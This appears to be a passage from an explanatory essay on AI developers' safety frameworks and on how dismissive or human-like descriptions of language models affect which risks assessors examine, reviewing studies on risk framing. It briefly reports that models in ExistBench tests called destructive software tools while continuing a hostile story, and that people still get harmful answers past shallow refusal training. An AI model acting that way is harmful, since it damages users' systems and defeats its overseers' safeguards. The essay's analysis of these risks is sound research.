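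One reply to this criticism is that Anthropic has acted even when its verdict was uncertain. It applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 without being sure they were necessary. It also judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but still blocked almost all biology questions in Fable 5, the public version, at release, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes.

The post acknowledges both decisions but objects that they were voluntary. A company that adds safeguards voluntarily can also remove them, and outsiders can't tell what evidence would make it act next time. The Next Web notes that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models in 2026. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since blocking nearly all biology questions also blocks students and doctors, but it didn't base the change on a warning level set in advance.

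Intermediate levels would help only if developers kept to them. Mowshowitz expects a leading developer to rewrite a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to add safeguards before a model reaches the threshold if that model seems dangerous. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions this way so far, but he wants them to honour their thresholds even when that seems unnecessary, because a commitment is meant to stop a company from finding excuses when it is in a hurry. A ten-day warning level would be clearer than CB-2, but a company could change that too.

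### Misinformation and abusive text

These thresholds are for catastrophes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also requires the harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. A libel against a baker is far too small to qualify, and even a large disinformation campaign may do its damage too gradually.

OpenAI's earlier framework included persuasion, but version 2 removed it because it didn't meet these criteria. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as technical standards that show where a picture or video came from.

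Anthropic likewise leaves misinformation and abuse out of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and covers them in its usage policy. Its system cards report how models respond to harmful requests, including ones about elections. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse covers influence operations, surveillance and fraud alongside biology and hacking. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the *Responsible Scaling Policy* also has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic does test for hacking ability and restrict access to it.

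Large-scale manipulation is a partial exception. The EU code lists it among the risks that developers must assess, and Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's separate document on how it complies with the EU code and California's law also includes a threshold for harmful manipulation, which was used in Mythos 5.1's inconclusive influence-campaign test.

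None of the frameworks has a threshold for abuse aimed at one person. Developers train models to refuse requests for such abuse and can ban users who make them, but the frameworks would not require a developer to delay a release, however good the model was at writing it.

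## How dismissive descriptions of models affect which risks are assessed

Safety frameworks set thresholds only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and people's views of what a language model is may affect which dangers they consider. An assessor who thinks a model only repeats its training text may see no reason to test whether it can help design a new weapon. Assessors may also forget to check whether a model leaks phone numbers if they expect it to scheme. Researchers have argued about these effects much more than they have measured them.

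### What the stochastic parrots paper claimed

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the best-known dismissive description of language models, "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means involving chance), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They called a language model a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data "without any reference to meaning". A person who says "the oven is hot" usually wants to warn someone, but on their account a model that produces the same words isn't trying to convey anything, and the reader supplies the meaning.

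Bender and colleagues warned that people treat fluent text as if a responsible person had written it, although nobody may be answerable for whether it is true. Much of their paper is about the harm that can follow. For example, models can repeat stereotypes and abuse from web pages, and extremists could fill a recruitment forum with machine-written posts to make newcomers think they are among many like-minded people.

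In *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, a talk about the paper of that name, Bender (2022) described it as a survey and position paper with no new data or experiments, so it did not measure what models can or can't produce. Bender also told the audience that they had probably heard of the paper from the news before reading it. Google had asked Timnit Gebru to retract it or remove the Google co-authors' names, then fired her. The dispute drew intense media interest, so many people encountered the phrase "stochastic parrots" without the argument behind it.

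### From "no meaning" to "nothing new"

Two other descriptions are about as common. "Autocomplete" compares a chatbot to the software that suggests the next word on a phone, which is a fair account of pre-training. In his New Yorker essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the writer Ted Chiang (2023) compares ChatGPT to an image file that keeps an approximation of the original. In his account, a model stores a blurred version of the web, repackages it in different words, and fills the gaps with plausible errors. He gives the example of a photocopier that compressed a floor plan and labelled three rooms of different sizes as 14.13 square metres each.

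Each description captures something true about language models. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that they become "folk theories" when people extend them beyond their original scope to explain everything a model does. A folk theory is an informal explanation that guides how people treat a technology, and experts can hold one too. In this case, people go from a claim about meaning or compression to the claim that models can't produce anything new, which leads to the argument from public material.

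That argument's first premise is that models only rearrange public material. The parrots paper supports this premise only if a system without understanding can't produce a new and correct result. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, explains why a lack of understanding doesn't rule out such results. If "meaning" is the connection between language and the world outside it, a system that has only dealt with text has no access to meaning. But this implies nothing about how well the system performs tasks that consist entirely of text. For example, a translation program could build a detailed model of the world from text and use it to interpret every sentence. However good its translations were, by this definition it would still translate without reference to meaning.

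Whether a proof is correct also doesn't depend on whether its source understood anything. Lean certified the AI proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture by checking its steps. Lin gives the earlier example of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go and isn't a language model. In a game it won against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that almost no professional would have chosen. Professionals later adopted the idea without first having to settle whether AlphaGo understood Go.

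Some researchers have tested the parrot description as a hypothesis. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) describes an experiment with the invented phrase "winking at pringles", defined as indulging in frivolity. After one example, models could interpret new uses of it. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) gave five models tasks resembling invented languages and reports evidence that they abstract from meaning. The researchers could not guarantee that the models had never seen the rules, and ChatGPT seemed to recall part of one of them weeks after a pilot test. These experiments count against the idea that models only repeat familiar strings of words. They don't refute the original claim about meaning, because the models learned the new phrases from text too.

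The argument's second premise is that rearranged public material adds no risk. Bender and colleagues reject this for personal data, writing that the presence of someone's details online "doesn't mean there isn't additional harm in collecting" them and giving people another way to find them. They also suggest that a user might ask a model for "dangerous knowledge", such as advice on avoiding tax, and use its unreliable answer as clues for better searches. The paper therefore rejects one of the two premises of the argument when it is cited to show that models add nothing.

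A model's lack of understanding can increase risk. Millière argues that chatbot training gives models shallow habits of refusal instead of an ability to weigh conflicting rules, which helps to explain why people can still get harmful answers from them. Models can also do harm whether or not they intend it. In the ExistBench tests, models that were continuing a hostile story tended to call destructive software tools. The more usual view, that such limited models pose little risk, doesn't account for this. For example, an article in The Wire, an Indian news site, calls the risk of an AI disaster low because there is no obvious path from models that predict "the next word, sound, or pixel" to an AI with hostile intent.

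### What each description leaves out

Someone who thinks of a model as a copying machine tends to look for harm in the material it copied, such as private data or a copyrighted novel. They will find it harder to notice harm that depends on what the model does with that material.

| Description | Risks that are easy to see | Risks that are easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic parrot | Bias, abuse, text that nobody answers for | Discovery, help for skilled users |
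| Autocomplete | Fluent mistakes | Agents with tools, repeated attempts with a checker |
| Blurry JPEG of the web | Copyright, leaked private data, invented facts | Inference from scattered evidence, persuasion in conversation |
| Human-like mind | Deception, loss of human control | Biased decisions, the responsibility of the company |

These are tendencies, and a careful assessor could use any of the four descriptions and still cover every risk. The paper that the first description comes from discusses far more risks than the phrase suggests, including recruitment by extremists, which is a form of persuasion.

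Describing a model as "autocomplete" can obscure how much tools add to its abilities. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that connected a language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 out of 1 on a test of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Both kinds of system predict the next token, so "autocomplete" describes them equally well. But an assessor who tested only a model without tools would badly underestimate what a user could do with GeneGPT.

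### Underclaiming

Bowman uses "underclaiming" for statements that make the best current systems sound less capable than they are. People often underclaim by citing an old failure as a current limit. In 2017, two researchers made changes to the passages in a reading test that fooled leading models but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 on the ordinary test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on that version, yet later papers still cited the 2017 result as a weakness of current systems.

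Research on models' weaknesses also tends to lag behind the models. Bowman sampled ten such papers from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and half studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. The lag mattered because BERT did slightly worse than chance on one test of common sense, while a later model of similar design scored 96%. Anyone who read those papers alongside announcements of new models would have compared the new models' strengths with older models' weaknesses.

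A third way to underestimate models is to test them only on questions that a model got wrong. That model will score zero, however capable it is, and similar models will also do badly. Bowman finds this mistake in the parrots paper, which cites results on such filtered tests as evidence that no language understanding takes place.

Bowman sees two dangers in underclaiming. A company that finds a system useful will stop trusting researchers who insist that it doesn't work, and may then ignore their accurate warnings that it is biased. Governments and researchers will also prepare badly for more capable systems if they misjudge the current ones. Predicting future systems from current failures takes more care than predicting them from successes, because developers deliberately carry successes over to the next model and try to remove failures.

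The Boston laboratory trial can be misused in the same way. The trial was sound, but it tested models from mid-2025. An assessor who cites it as proof that "language models don't help novices in the laboratory" without mentioning the models' date is underclaiming.

Predictions about what models could never do have proved even less accurate. In 2025, Millière suggested that future models might give malicious users "original insights", beyond repeating dangerous information already online. One reason was research in which a model learned from examples of experiments in its prompt and correctly inferred causal relationships that hadn't appeared in its training, so training on next-word prediction evidently didn't rule out this ability. Millière presented help with new weapons as a possibility for later systems, and nobody has shown it since. But models have made discoveries in mathematics and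 software security, so an assessor who had dismissed the possibility of original insights because models "only predict text" would have been wrong within about a year.

Dismissive descriptions may also affect the public. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) accept that the parrot metaphor suited early models, but they think it fails for models that write out intermediate steps and learn from them. They add that text can differ fundamentally from human speech without being worse. They argue that people who know little about the technology might underestimate it, and so become more vulnerable to its risks and less inclined to demand regulation. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

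### Overclaiming

Exaggeration can distort an assessment just as badly. Bowman warns that inflated claims encourage people to use unreliable systems where mistakes do serious harm. In an example from the parrots paper, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. The software needed no dangerous new ability to do this harm, because someone trusted its fluent output too much.

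Test scores can mislead in the same direction. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors who could use GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An assessor who treated the model's 16-point lead as its benefit to doctors would have overestimated that benefit several times over. In a later trial, the doctor and the model first assessed each case separately, and the model then combined their assessments. Doctors' accuracy was 82% to 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources, so an estimate based only on the first trial would have been too low.

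Describing models in human-like language also raises a worry about responsibility. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) quotes the argument that such language fuels hype and covers up the harm that AI does. If people think a chatbot decides things for itself, they may overlook the company that built or deployed it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information. According to Lin, the tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible and held the airline liable.

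The broadest objection is that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake pornography, and serves the interests of technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) summarise this critique, made by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The Wire suggests that such talk may serve companies because they give up much less by warning of a hypothetical disaster than by paying to fix the damage their products do now. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial from 2023 that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks".

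The safety frameworks are partly consistent with this worry, since they have thresholds for weapons but none for abuse aimed at one person. But the difference in severity alone could explain that gap, so it doesn't show that stories about extinction caused it.

A company's motive does not show how large a risk is. Companies can profit from dismissive descriptions of their models as well as from impressive ones. A developer that wants to avoid rules on weapons can say that its model only repeats public information, then tell investors that the model is about to transform science. Both statements might be false. Assessors can guard against this by asking for test results in each case.

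### Experiments on how people describe AI risk

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about distraction directly. In three experiments between February and June 2024, they recruited 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Participants saw five news items about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. Both groups then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

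The items about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the change in the third was too small to be conclusive. In every group of the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

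In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and there was no such difference in the third experiment, which had more participants. Overall, the study is good evidence that reading a few headlines doesn't stop people caring about present harms.

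The result is much weaker evidence about institutions than about individuals. A person can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but a team with a fixed budget has to divide it between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested human-like wording in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave Americans seven or eight pages to read about language models or recommendation systems. One version mentioned how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The 815 people in the analysis answered questions before and after reading, on subjects such as responsibility for harm, loss of human control and whether safety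 testing works.

Whether a text used human-like verbs made little difference, and what it said about danger mattered more. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was unclear on one. The evidence was less clear for language models alone, where it favoured no effect on seven measures, was unclear on five and weakly supported an effect on one. By contrast, 97 people who read articles about catastrophic dangers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing.

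Inie and colleagues had similarly found that describing a product in human-like language made no overall difference when 954 people chose which of two imaginary products, one described that way and one not, they would trust more. Bender was one of the researchers, so the result didn't come from people inclined to defend such language.

The public also seems to care most about dangers to people's everyday lives. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue, partly from tests of campaign messages, that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about its effects on jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction haven't led to lasting public action.

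### Do descriptions change formal assessments?

These experiments provide no direct evidence that dismissive descriptions change formal risk assessments. They compared human-like wording with neutral wording, or one kind of risk with another, and none tested "stochastic parrot" or "autocomplete". The participants were members of the public who read for less than an hour. Professional assessors know more and have test results, which may make them less sensitive to wording, but they also work with the same descriptions for years, which may make them more sensitive.

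Official documents come closer to showing that dismissive descriptions affect which risks are assessed. The US biotechnology commission's 2024 conclusion and California's SB 53 both discount risks from public information, so the argument from public material has reached people who write reports and laws. But they could have arrived at it without hearing models described as parrots, and neither document shows whether that description changed what they wrote.

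Lin examined scientific publishers' rules for authors who use AI. The Association for Psychological Science warns that a model "may have reproduced substantial text from other sources". Lin objects that this focuses on near-exact copying and gives too little weight to a more common problem, borrowing arguments or methods without credit. An assessment of dangerous instructions could have the same gap if it searched only for matching words. This is one researcher's reading of the policies, and it can't show why the publishers chose their wording.

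Researchers could fairly easily test whether the way a model is described affects which risks assessors investigate. They could give professional assessors identical test results for the same model, describe it to half of them as a text predictor and to the others as a problem-solving system, and compare which risks each group chose to investigate.

### Neutral wording for an assessment

An assessor can avoid most of the dispute by describing what a particular system did in a particular test. Lin recommends naming the tools and settings as well as the model, and describing abilities as tasks the system can perform. The figures below are invented.

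| Loaded wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|
| It is only autocomplete. | The model could search the web and run code during the test. |
| It just repeats its training data. | Reviewers found the same method in a 2015 paper after two hours of searching. |
| It can't invent anything. | In 200 attempts, this version gave no working method that reviewers couldn't find elsewhere. |
| It understands virology. | It answered 58% of the questions on a virology test correctly. |
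| It wanted to deceive the user. | It gave the user false information in 12 of 100 conversations. |

Bowman proposes adding three details to reports of model failures: the kind of model that failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one.

Assessors should report novelty, correctness and uplift in separate sentences. If a model had suggested chickpea meringue in 2010, an assessor could have written: "In 3 of 100 attempts, the model, which had no search tool, suggested whipping the liquid from a tin of chickpeas. Two cooks searched the web for four hours and found no earlier description of this. One of them whipped the liquid, and it formed a stable foam. We have not tested whether beginners make better meringue with the model than without it."
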